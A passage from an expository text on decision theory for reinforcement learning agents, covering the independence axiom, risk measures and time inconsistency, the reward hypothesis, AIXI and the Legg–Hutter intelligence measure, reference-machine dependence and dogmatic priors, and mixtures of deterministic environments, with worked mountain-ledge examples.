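| Chance of at least 9 | 0.8 | 0 | q < 1 |
| Expected log(1 + reward) | 1.92 | 2.08 | q < 0.133 |
| Mean of the worst fifth | 0 | 7 | q < 0.06 |
| Worst case | 0 | 7 | q = 0 |

At q = 0.2, the worst fifth of crossings are the ones in which the agent slips, so their mean is 0. The road is better on three of the five criteria and the ledge on the other two. At q = 0, the ledge is better on all five, so we could not tell which criterion agents used if we only saw them choose in that case.

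(The agreement at q = 0 depends on the target. If the target were 5, both paths would reach it for certain and the criterion would not distinguish between them.)

The chance of reaching a target is also an expected utility, with u equal to 1 at or above the target and 0 below it. The first three rows of the table therefore satisfy the axioms, while CVaR and the worst case do not.

A common argument for the plain average is that luck evens out. If the agent crosses the mountain 100 times at q = 0.2, always taking the ledge has about a 99% chance of earning more in total than always taking the road. This assumes that the agent can carry on after a slip and that rewards add. If each gain or loss instead multiplies the agent's wealth, as with repeated bets of a fixed share of it, the typical long-run result depends on the average logarithm of the multipliers. The online essay *On The Independence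 Axiom* uses this as a reason to give up independence, but an agent that maximises the expected logarithm of its final wealth still maximises an expected utility.

### When an agent abandons its own plan

The best-known argument for independence is about carrying out plans. Suppose an agent ranks policies by the mean of the worst half of their outcomes. Someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, the agent gets 10. On tails, it chooses between a guaranteed 4 and a second fair toss that gives either 10 or 0.

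Before the first toss, the agent compares two plans by the mean of the worst half of their outcomes. If it plans to take the 4, it gets 10 half the time and 4 half the time, so the mean of the worst half is 4. If it plans to gamble, it gets 10 three quarters of the time and nothing one quarter of the time. The worst half is then equal parts zeros and tens, with a mean of 5, so the agent plans to gamble.

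Suppose the coin lands tails and the agent applies the same criterion to the remaining options. The sure option scores 4 and the worst half of the gamble is 0, so the agent takes the 4, even though it had already allowed for the coin landing tails.

This is called time inconsistency. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (2021) describes it as a known result of optimising "static" risk measures, which score the whole distribution of totals once, from the start. It also violates independence. The sure 4 ranks above the gamble when the two are compared alone, but below it when each is mixed with an even chance of 10.

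The economist Peter Hammond showed more generally that if an agent always carries out its plans, and at each point chooses only on the basis of what is still possible, its preferences must satisfy independence. *On The Independence Axiom* accepts the proof but rejects the second condition. A "resolute" agent would gamble after tails because that was part of the best plan, even though the gamble now looks worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this makes sense, since the agent would be choosing against its own preferences at the time. If keeping to its plans matters to the agent, its ranking of the outcomes should already reflect that.

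A "sophisticated" agent instead predicts that it will take the 4 and plans accordingly, so it never breaks a plan. But before the first toss, it would give up 0.5 to have the gamble locked in, because the mean of its worst half would then be 4.5 instead of 4. An agent that could trust itself to follow its plan would get the same gamble without giving up anything.

Agents can also abandon their plans when nothing is random, if their preferences change. Ulysses knew that the sirens' song would change what he wanted and what would happen if he heard it untied, so he had himself tied to the mast. If an agent's ranking of complete histories stays fixed, it never has reason to abandon its plan in a known deterministic environment, because halfway along the best history, the rest of that history is still the best way to continue. When outcomes are random, an agent can come to prefer a different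 plan even if it uses the same formula throughout.

This also matters for computing policies, because the Bellman equation builds the best plan from the best continuations, and with CVaR the best continuation considered alone may not belong to the best plan. One solution is to apply the risk measure at every step, working backwards. After tails, the agent chooses the 4 because the gamble scores 0. At the start, it therefore has an even chance of 10 or 4, which scores 4, the mean of the worst half. The agent now sticks to its plan, and its policy can be computed with a recursion like Bellman's. But a plan's score is no longer the mean of the worst half of its totals, so the plan to gamble now scores 0 instead of 5.

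The other solution is to keep the original measure and have the agent track the risk level as part of the state. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes this method. In the example, the agent starts at a level of one half. After tails it is already in the bad half, so the level can rise to 1, which means averaging over all remaining outcomes. The gamble then scores 5 against 4, as in the original plan. However, *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) finds that the value this method calculates can differ from a policy's true CVaR unless the risk levels can be assigned consistently.

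### When summed reward can express a goal

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Bowling and his co-authors asked exactly which preferences over random histories can be expressed this way.

If the reward may depend on the whole history, the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are sufficient. They give every history a utility, and we can define the reward for each step as the resulting change in utility, so the rewards add up to the utility of the history. But this has little practical use, because calculating the reward requires remembering everything that has happened.

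For a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action (a Markov reward), Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires the preference between them to be γ(t) times as strong as before, where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on t. If it is 1, for example, an agent with an equal chance of either future does not care which of them the extra step delays. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if its utility has the form

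u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where h is whatever follows t. This is a discounted sum of rewards, except that the discount may vary from step to step. An earlier paper, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), had also found that such a multiplier may be needed, and that a plain sum is enough only under a further condition called additivity.

Some simple goals fail the fifth axiom even when nothing is random. Suppose an agent goes through two rooms and has to press left in one and right in the other, in either order. Pressing right in the second room is good if the agent pressed left in the first, and bad otherwise. A Markov reward for the second press has to be the same in both cases, so it cannot express this goal unless the state includes the first press.

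Other goals fail because of how they treat chance. Suppose the agent wants the highest expected reward with no more than a 10% chance of a fall. At q = 0.2 it has to take the road. Now suppose there is an even chance that a storm will keep it at home, with no reward and no fall. Planning to take the ledge then carries a 10% chance of a fall, which is within the limit, and has an expected reward of 4, compared with 3.5 for the road. The agent switches to the ledge because of a possible storm that has nothing to do with either path, which violates independence.

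A penalty for variance causes a similar problem. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to add 0 or 1. Always adding 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Adding the opposite of what came first gives exactly 1 every time, which is better if the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and say that adding information to the state solves it. This does let a summed reward produce the right choice here, but a variance penalty also violates independence, so no extra memory can turn the preference into an expected sum. With a penalty of 3, for example, a sure 2 is better than a sure 1, but an even chance of 2 or 1 scores only 0.75, which is worse than a sure 1.

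Later work mostly disputes whether goals should have to satisfy the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that a reward function cannot represent aims that are incomparable or have no common measure. Shakerinava and colleagues keep the recursive form but replace the single reward with a list of rewards in order of priority, which allows for "safety first". Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, point out that the theorem also depends on how one derives preferences over policies from preferences over histories. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if its histories are at least as good at every length from some point on. Abel and Ho find this rule natural but "just one choice".

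Reinforcement learning systems also often get a bonus for acting unpredictably, partly to encourage exploration. The resulting "softmax" policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β is a constant. Even when the ledge is certain to hold, an agent with β = 1 takes the road about 5% of the time. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, notes that the bonus violates the independence axiom, and solves this by applying the axiom only to the environment's randomness, not to the agent's own choices. Whether to include the bonus then depends on whether the agent should value being able to choose.

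### Histories whose probabilities do not add up to one

All of these criteria assume that the probabilities of the possible outcomes add up to 1, but for universal agents such as AIXI, the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. This is because these agents consider every program that might be generating their observations, and some programs produce a few observations and then run forever without producing another. No algorithm can identify and remove all of these programs.

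In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter consider two ways to interpret the missing probability. It could be the chance that the agent dies, ending the history and leaving the agent with only the rewards it has already received. Or it could represent ignorance, in which case the history continues but the agent has no idea how. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of distributing the missing probability among the possible continuations.

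Suppose the agent believes that the ledge gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.8, and its beliefs leave the other 0.2 unspecified. If the missing 0.2 is the probability of death, the ledge is worth 8. If it represents ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter use the *Choquet integral*, which for these beliefs is the lowest expected value over the whole set of distributions. The result depends on the worst possible reward. The ledge is worth 8 if that reward is 0, 9 if it is 5, and 4 if it is −20, which is less than the road is worth.

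For a total reward R that is never negative, the integral is

∫₀^∞ ν(R ≥ b) db

where ν(R ≥ b) is the probability the agent assigns to getting at least b. If the worst possible reward is 5, this probability is 1 up to b = 5 and 0.8 from there to 10, so the integral is 5 + 4 = 9.

The usual recursive value in universal agent theory is the sum of discounted rewards, each weighted by the probability of the history up to that point. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it equals the Choquet integral if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward. The worst continuation then gives zero reward forever, which has the same value as death.

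If 0 is not a possible reward, the death and ignorance interpretations can rank policies differently. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but each time it is taken there is a one-half chance that the history stops before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, .... Always playing safe has value 1 under either interpretation. Always taking the risk has value 2/3 if stopping means death. If stopping means ignorance, the value is 4/3, because the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every remaining step.

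The Choquet integral also works for utility functions that are not sums of rewards, which lets Wyeth and Hutter define a version of AIXI with more general goals. They require the utility function to be continuous, which here means that very late events can change the utility only slightly. Without this requirement, there may be no best policy, even if nothing is random. For example, suppose the agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t, with no discounting. The agent should press the button eventually, but pressing it one step later always gives a larger reward.

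For utilities that are never negative, the Choquet value equals the ordinary expected utility when each history that stops early gets the utility of its worst possible continuation. It therefore satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if we count unfinished histories as outcomes. Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that ignorance justifies this much pessimism. They suggest possibly looking instead for a principled way to rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, although in the ledge example that would turn a 0.8 chance of getting 10 into a certainty.

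## Universal agents and the Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

The criteria so far rank policies within a single environment. To judge whether an agent is general, we must also combine its results from many environments. Legg and Hutter do this with a weighted sum. They looked for what well-known definitions of human intelligence have in common, settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and formalized each part of that phrase.

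### The formula

They call the score of a policy π its universal intelligence, and write it with the Greek letter upsilon:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in μ, and represents the ability to achieve goals. E represents the wide range of environments, and contains every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

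The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of environment μ, and this weighting is the universal prior. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. The programs run on one fixed computer, the reference machine, which must be universal (able to simulate any other computer). A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, whereas most strings of a trillion binary digits have no description much shorter than themselves. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment with a complexity of 20 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one with a complexity of 30 bits.

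The weights cannot all be equal, because infinitely many equal weights have no finite sum. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, after 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

An agent that follows Occam's razor can still be unlucky. In one of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who answers yes gets the note. By the 13th note any sensible player has learned to answer yes, but this man shoots players who answer yes to the 13th. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive. The sensible player does worse in this environment but better on average, because the same game without the shooting has a shorter description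 and so a larger weight.

An environment's weight depends only on the length of its shortest description, not on how difficult the environment is. A complex environment may have an intricate structure and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

Legg and Hutter check that the score puts some simple agents in a sensible order. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it fails at everything except chess, which has a small weight. A basic learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation scores higher. It still fails in an environment that gives reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one, so an agent that remembers its last two actions scores higher again. Both learners do badly in an environment modelled on a playground slide, where resting at the bottom always gives a small reward, while climbing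 gives none but leads to a slide down that gives sixteen times the reward for resting at that step. An agent that looks two steps ahead can solve this problem. Both environments, which test memory and foresight respectively, are deterministic.

### A class of three ledges

We can calculate the sum for a class of three environments. Suppose the agent crosses the mountain twice, and we divide the rewards by 20 so that the total never exceeds 1. A safe ledge crossing then pays 0.5, a slip pays 0 and the road pays 0.35. The ledge always holds in the first environment, always fails in the second, and holds with probability one half in the third, independently each time. Suppose also that the shortest programs for these environments are 2, 3 and 3 bits long (real ones would be much longer), which gives weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8.

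| Policy | Value if ledge always holds | Value if ledge always fails | Value if ledge is random | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road both times | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.350 |
| Ledge both times | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3125 |
| Ledge first, then road only after a slip | 1 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.3625 |

The last policy's score is 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 0.35 + 1/8 × 0.55. This is the highest score, although the road does better in two of the three environments. The random ledge contributes its expected total reward to the sum, as the other two environments do.

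### Why the environments may be random

Legg and Hutter wanted the largest reasonable class of environments. They could not admit every probability law, because most laws have no finite description and too little structure for an agent to learn from. They excluded these by requiring the law to be computable. Their argument does not need the further restriction that the environment be deterministic. They add that no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense. For example, a computer can calculate the probabilities that quantum theory gives, even though the theory does not determine the outcomes.

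If the universe turned out not to be computable, they expect a computable approximation would be accurate in a huge range of situations, so an agent with a high score would probably still do well.

Allowing probabilistic laws also keeps descriptions of random environments short. The law "each toss lands heads with probability one half" takes only a few bits to state. A program that outputs one particular list of a thousand tosses usually needs about a thousand bits, so its weight is around 2^(−1000), although there are 2^1000 such lists.

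### AIXI

The weighted sum of a policy's values is also its value in a single environment, the mixture of all the environments in the class. Writing w(ν) for the weight of environment ν, the mixture ξ assigns the responses e₁ … eₜ the probability

ξ(e₁ … eₜ | a₁ … aₜ) = Σ w(ν) ν(e₁ … eₜ | a₁ … aₜ)

when the agent's actions are a₁ … aₜ. AIXI is the policy with the highest value in this mixture, so by definition no agent has a higher score. (If several policies tie, any of them counts as AIXI.) Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a slightly larger class than the original measure, with discounting and with environments that may stop responding, but the relation between AIXI and the score is the same.

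AIXI has to do two things at every step, namely update its beliefs and plan. For the first, it multiplies the weight of each environment by the probability that this environment gave to the history h, and divides by the total:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) ν(h) / ξ(h)

In the class of three ledges, the weights 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 normalize to initial probabilities of 1/2 for the ledge that always holds and 1/4 each for the ledge that always fails and the random ledge. If the first crossing succeeds, the agent can rule out the ledge that always fails. Success had a probability of only one half on the random ledge, so the probability of that ledge falls to 0.2 and the probability of the ledge that always holds rises to 0.8. The next crossing will then succeed with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If the agent slips on the first crossing instead, the next will succeed with probability 1/6.

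The planning step, called expectimax, alternates averages and maxima as the Bellman equation does. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes it out for an agent that lives until step m. In the notation used here, the agent chooses the action aₜ that maximises

Σ over eₜ, max over aₜ₊₁, Σ over eₜ₊₁, … , max over aₘ, Σ over eₘ of (rₜ + … + rₘ) ξ(eₜ … eₘ | h, aₜ … aₘ)

The agent works through this from right to left. With one crossing left after a success, the ledge is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the road 0.35, so it would take the ledge. After a slip, the ledge is worth about 0.08, so it would take the road. Now it can evaluate the first crossing. The ledge holds with probability 5/8, which makes it worth 0.3125 immediately, less than the road. But the result will also improve the second choice, and the total is 0.3125 + 5/8 × 0.45 + 3/8 × 0.35 = 0.725. Starting on the road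 teaches the agent nothing and leads to 0.7. The agent therefore tries the ledge, and we get the winning policy from the table. (Multiplying 0.725 by the total weight of 1/2 gives its score, 0.3625.)

The agent needs no separate exploration rule because its planning accounts for how future observations will update its beliefs, and therefore for the value of information. It may still explore too little to ever learn the best policy.

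The agent can learn from the history even if every environment in the class is deterministic. Without the random ledge, the agent would still give the first crossing a 2/3 chance of success.

No computer can run AIXI, since no algorithm can calculate K for every environment. Planning would also be far too slow, because with two actions and two possible responses per step, there are about 10³⁰ branches after 50 steps. Hutter defined a computable version, AIXItl, that does at least as well, in a formal sense, as any other agent limited to computing time t and program length l. However, AIXItl itself takes time of order t × 2^l.

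A computable policy can still get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Leike and Hutter prove this with a lookup table of everything AIXI would do in its first k steps, since discounting means that later steps add almost nothing to the score when k is large. Each table exists, although no algorithm can produce it for every k. The philosopher Ned Block used a giant lookup table to argue that intelligent behaviour does not prove intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that their definition concerns what an agent can achieve, regardless of how it does so.

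### The choice of reference machine

The most serious objection to the measure is that it depends on the choice of reference machine. A program written for one universal machine will run on another if we put a translator in front of it, so changing machines changes K(μ) by no more than the length of a translator, for every environment μ. But a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, and some weights may rise while others fall.

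One bit can change the ranking of the three ledges. Suppose another machine needs 3 bits for the ledge that always holds and 2 for the one that always fails. The road still scores 0.35, but the policy that tries the ledge first now scores 0.281, so the best policy under this machine is never to try the ledge.

*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) shows that the choice of universal machine can make the measure depend almost entirely on one environment. For any environment, one can build a universal machine on which the one-bit program "1" describes that environment, while programs for all others must begin with a long string of zeros. The chosen environment then has a weight of 1/2, and the others together have as little weight as one likes. If the chosen environment is chess, an agent's score is almost exactly half its result at chess, so Deep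 Blue scores higher than any versatile agent that plays chess less well.

Leike and Hutter show that AIXI can behave badly if its prior comes from an unsuitable machine. They start with an ordinary mixture ξ and any computable policy π, such as "do nothing". They construct an environment that responds exactly like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. The two make identical predictions while the agent follows π, so no observation during that time makes the punishing environment less probable. Deviating has an expected value below ε, where the maximum possible value is 1. AIXI therefore follows π as long as the expected value of doing so exceeds ε.

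Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of binary digits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and π gets only every third digit right. AIXI with this prior also gets only a third of them right, which is worse than guessing by coin toss. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem because it ignores threats to later rewards. It follows that AIXI with one machine's prior can score close to the minimum on another machine's scale, and that on some machine's scale an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

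Prediction is much less sensitive than action to the choice of universal machine. On any computable deterministic sequence, a predictor using the universal prior makes a number of errors at most proportional to the sequence's complexity, so a different machine adds only a fixed number of errors. The difference arises because a predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed, while an agent with a bad prior may never take the action that would show the prior was wrong.

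Legg and Hutter had acknowledged that the choice of machine can change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents if the machine is simple, but admitted that nobody had found an elegant solution. One proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine. This would exclude some strange cases, such as a prior Leike and Hutter construct under which every policy is equally good for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. The shortest program on the machine they use is longer than m bits.

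The proposal works less well against dogmatic priors. Leike and Hutter calculate that the dogmatic machine can imitate the ordinary one with about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or 10 bits for ε = 0.001. In the other direction, the translator mainly has to describe the ordinary machine, ε and the policy π, which can be as short as "do nothing". We would also have to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

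These problems also arise in a class of deterministic environments. Hibbard's construction works for any environment. The dogmatic prior needs a small change, because the mixture ξ is not deterministic. We can give each deterministic environment a modified copy that behaves identically until the agent departs from π and gives zero reward afterwards, and put nearly all the prior weight on these copies.

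### Pareto optimality

One way to avoid the reference machine is to compare policies without weights. A policy is *Pareto optimal* in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. For the three ledges, taking the ledge both times is not Pareto optimal, because switching to the road after a slip does equally well on the ledge that always holds and better on the other two.

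If we add a fourth environment, in which the ledge fails on the first crossing and holds on the second, taking the ledge both times becomes Pareto optimal. It earns 0.5 there, compared with 0.35 for switching to the road, so no other policy now does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Suppose a second policy did dominate the first in this way. At some history the two must choose different actions. There is a computable environment that leads up to this history and then gives reward 1 forever after the first policy's action and 0 forever after any other, so the second policy does worse in it. Hutter had proved earlier that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but this property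 does not distinguish AIXI from a policy that does nothing.

The environment in this proof is deterministic, since it gives every response a probability of 0 or 1. Restricting the class to deterministic environments therefore does not solve the problem with Pareto optimality. A restriction helps only if it removes the environments that reward arbitrary behaviour.

### No free lunch

Another way to avoid favouring particular environments is to give equal weight to all environments of the same size. Hibbard tried this with deterministic finite-state machines, each defined by a table that lists the next state, the observation and the reward for every state and action. He considered only machines that never return to an earlier state during the test, and proved that every agent gets the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards (0.5 if the rewards are 0 and 1).

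For any state and action, the proof pairs each table that gives a reward of 1 there with a table that gives 0 there and is otherwise identical. The agent visits the state at most once, and until it acts there, the two tables give it the same responses. Therefore, among the tables consistent with what the agent has seen so far, half give a reward of 1 and half give 0. This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready had proved for search algorithms.

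Each table is deterministic, but an agent that does not know which one it faces can predict the rewards no better than coin tosses. The agent can learn only in environments where the past helps predict the future, and determinism does not guarantee this. The same argument applies to tables with random rewards, as long as the class is symmetric with respect to rewards.

Hibbard noted that the physical universe probably never repeats a state either, because irreversible processes are always occurring somewhere. People can still predict a good deal of it, because new situations resemble old ones. Hibbard therefore wanted weights that favour environments with such resemblance, and proposed drawing environments from programs written in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables. Program length would have an upper limit, and also a lower limit to prevent a handful of very short programs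 from determining the score. The programs could also use a source of true random numbers.

The universal prior also avoids the theorem, because environments with short programs tend to have regularities. Hibbard objects that this prior makes the test too easy. Environments with longer programs usually pose harder problems and so arguably deserve more weight, but in an infinite class the weights must eventually shrink towards zero. A few lucky actions at the start of very simple environments may therefore count for more than good decisions in difficult ones. This applies to both deterministic and stochastic classes.

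### Universal agents without a model of the environment

AIXI is *model-based*, meaning that it predicts how the environment will respond and plans accordingly. Most practical reinforcement learning is *model-free*, and learns directly which actions lead to high rewards. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) present AIQI, the first model-free agent proven to be near-optimal in general environments.

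AIQI considers many rules for predicting its total discounted reward over the next H steps, given the history and its next action. It weights these rules by how well they have predicted so far, just as AIXI weights environments. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted total, but with a small probability τ it picks an action at random. Because the agent learns each total only after H steps, AIQI uses several predictors in rotation. Each one predicts once every N steps, with N at least H, so the total it last predicted is always known before it predicts again.

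Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's shortfall against the best policy eventually stays below any chosen positive bound in both deterministic and stochastic environments. Even in a deterministic environment, AIQI generally has to predict probabilities, because its own random actions make its future rewards uncertain.

The proof assumes a "grain of truth", meaning that the rules AIQI considers include the correct one. This condition is demanding because the correct rule depends on AIQI's future actions, which depend on its predictions. The guarantee also concerns only the long run, whereas the Legg–Hutter score counts rewards from the first step, so AIQI could make serious mistakes early on and score far below AIXI. AIQI also has trouble learning from another agent's experience, because it would learn the value of an action when the *other* agent chooses all later actions.

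### Agents that are part of their environment

The Legg–Hutter measure and AIXI both treat the agent as separate from its environment. This causes difficulties for AIXI when the environment contains other agents. AIXI considers only computable environments, but it is not itself computable, so it cannot consider a world that contains a second AIXI.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) replace environments with "universes" that include the agent. Their agent predicts both its own actions and its observations, and is uncertain about both. Its prior favours universes with short descriptions. To ensure that the true universe is among those the agent considers, they use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. Kim and Lee point to the same device as a way to satisfy their own assumption.

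The new agents can behave differently from AIXI even when nothing is random. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An agent that treats its opponent as a separate part of the environment defects. The agent of Meulemans and colleagues treats its own choice as evidence about what its copy will choose, so it can cooperate. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents, and therefore has more weight under the prior, so Meulemans and colleagues do not have to assume that agents resemble one another.

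Decision theorists have long disputed whether this is the rational way to choose. Environments that contain copies of the agent also pose a problem for the Legg–Hutter measure. The measure compares policies by placing each of them in the same environments, but changing the agent's policy changes any environment that contains its copies.

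## Rewriting a random environment as deterministic ones

The Legg–Hutter measure includes random environments, but there is a strong argument that it could have left them out. We can rewrite any random environment as a collection of deterministic ones by making all of its random draws before the agent starts. An agent that does well enough in the deterministic environments should then do well in the random ones. The argument is correct for expected reward but not for regret, and it needs care when the environment runs forever.

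### Fixing the draws in advance

The random ledge in the class of three ledges holds with probability one half on each of two crossings. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each crossing beforehand and writes down the results in a list, called a seed. There are four equally likely seeds: hold–hold, hold–slip, slip–hold and slip–slip. Given any one seed, the ledge is deterministic. The agent does not see the seed, so it cannot tell from its observations whether the tosses took place in advance or as it stepped onto the ledge.

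This works for any probabilities. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2000) uses an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as the seed, one for each step. A fixed function then gives the next state from the current state, the action and the number. If an action leads to one state with probability 1/3 and to another with probability 2/3, the function returns the first state when the number is at most 1/3 and the second otherwise. Such a function exists for every probability distribution over next states. Most simulators already contain one, since they are programs that call a random number generator. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) uses the same fact, known as the reparameterization lemma, to design agents that explore. The agent cannot see the noise before it acts, but it can infer afterwards which values would explain what happened.

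### Why the values agree

Suppose the interaction lasts m steps, with finitely many possible actions and responses. A deterministic environment d is then a finite table that lists one response, d(h, a), for each history h and action a. To turn a stochastic environment μ into such tables, we draw every entry independently, using the probabilities μ(e | h, a). The probability of drawing the table d is

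w(d) = product over all h and a of μ(d(h, a) | h, a)

Now take any actions a₁ … aₘ and responses e₁ … eₘ. A table gives these responses to these actions if it has the right entries in m particular places. Its other entries can be anything, and their probabilities add up to 1. The total weight of the tables that give these responses is therefore

μ(e₁ | a₁) × μ(e₂ | a₁e₁, a₂) × … × μ(eₘ | a₁e₁ … aₘ₋₁eₘ₋₁, aₘ)

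This is also the probability that μ gives to the same responses. Whatever the policy, the mixture of tables and the original environment make every history equally likely. The total reward depends only on the history, so

V(π, μ) = Σ w(d) V(π, d)

The policy "ledge first, then road only after a slip" earns 1, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.35 on the four seeds. The average, 0.55, is the policy's value on the random ledge.

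Hutter introduced AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). The paper uses a version of this identity to prove that an agent chooses the same actions whether it plans with a probability law or with the matching collection of weighted deterministic environments.

The identity holds for averages but fails for some other criteria, such as the mean of the worst fifth of outcomes. If the agent crosses once at q = 0.2, it gets a reward of 10 on the seeds where the ledge holds and 0 on the others. Each seed has only one outcome, so the mean of its worst fifth is that reward, and the weighted sum over seeds is 8. On the random ledge, the mean of the worst fifth is 0.

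### When a comparison carries over

The identity implies that if one policy does at least as well as another in every deterministic environment, it also does at least as well in every stochastic one, because the same weights apply to both policies. If neither policy randomises, this also holds for criteria such as the mean of the worst fifth of outcomes, because the first policy's total is at least as high on every seed.

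The comparison has to cover every seed, however. Suppose we test two policies only on the ledge that always holds and the ledge that always fails, which are the first and last rows of this table:

| Seed | Ledge first, then road only after a slip | Ledge first, then road |
|---|---|---|
| Hold, hold | 1 | 0.85 |
| Hold, slip | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Slip, hold | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Slip, slip | 0.35 | 0.35 |
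| Average | 0.55 | 0.6 |

The policy in the middle column is at least as good in both tests but worse on the random ledge. The tests did not include the seed on which the ledge holds once and then fails.

Including every computable deterministic environment causes a different problem. Leike and Hutter's proof about Pareto optimality implies that if two policies ever act differently, each does worse than the other in some environment, so there is no comparison to carry over to random environments. The result is therefore useful only for smaller classes, which must still contain the deterministic environment for every seed of the random environments we care about. For an agent that averages over environments, the identity itself is more useful.

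### AIXI without random environments

The usual definition of AIXI, which Meulemans and colleagues also use, is based on a mixture of probability laws. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes AIXI with deterministic programs instead. A program q reads the agent's actions and prints the responses, and its weight is 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The mixture is then

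ξ(e₁ … eₘ | a₁ … aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

where the sum runs over all programs that answer a₁ … aₘ with e₁ … eₘ. Planning works as before, but learning becomes simpler. AIXI eliminates every program that has made a wrong prediction, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. Hutter adds that noisy environments "are automatically included", because they are mixtures of deterministic ones. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give both versions of the formula and call them formally equivalent.

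One might worry that random environments get too little weight this way, since any particular long list of coin tosses has a tiny weight. But there are many such lists. Suppose the law of a fair coin takes 20 bits to describe. We can make a program for any particular list of n tosses by writing those 20 bits followed by the n results, so it is about 20 + n bits long. There are 2ⁿ of these programs, and their total weight is

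2ⁿ × 2^(−(20 + n)) = 2^(−20)

which is the weight of the law itself. For ten tosses, that means 1,024 programs of 30 bits each.

The agent also learns at the same speed. Each toss eliminates half of the remaining programs and so halves their total weight. In the version with probability laws, the weight of the coin law halves too, because the law gave each result a probability of one half. Suppose a rival program of 25 bits prints heads forever. In either version, it starts with 1/32 of the weight of the fair coin, matches it after five heads in a row, and has 32 times the weight after ten.

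(Other probabilities need a different number of bits. For a ledge that slips with probability 1/4, a program can read two bits per crossing and make the ledge slip if both are 1. For a probability of 0.3, it can compare random bits with the binary digits of 0.3 until the two differ, which takes two bits on average.)

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, made this calculation exact for sequence prediction, where there are no actions. Every working program for their universal machine consists of a code for some other machine T, followed by an input for T, which corresponds to the coin tosses. The weights 2^(−length) of all the shortest inputs that make T print a string x add up to the probability that T prints x when its input comes from a fair coin. Grouping the programs by T therefore turns a sum over deterministic programs into a weighted sum of probability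 laws. Wood and his colleagues also proved the converse, that any universal mixture of probability laws can be written as a sum over programs on some universal machine.

Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, apply this result to agents. They argue that an agent that believes its environment is a computable deterministic program acts exactly like one with beliefs about a much larger set of environments that involve chance, so the belief is less restrictive than it may seem.

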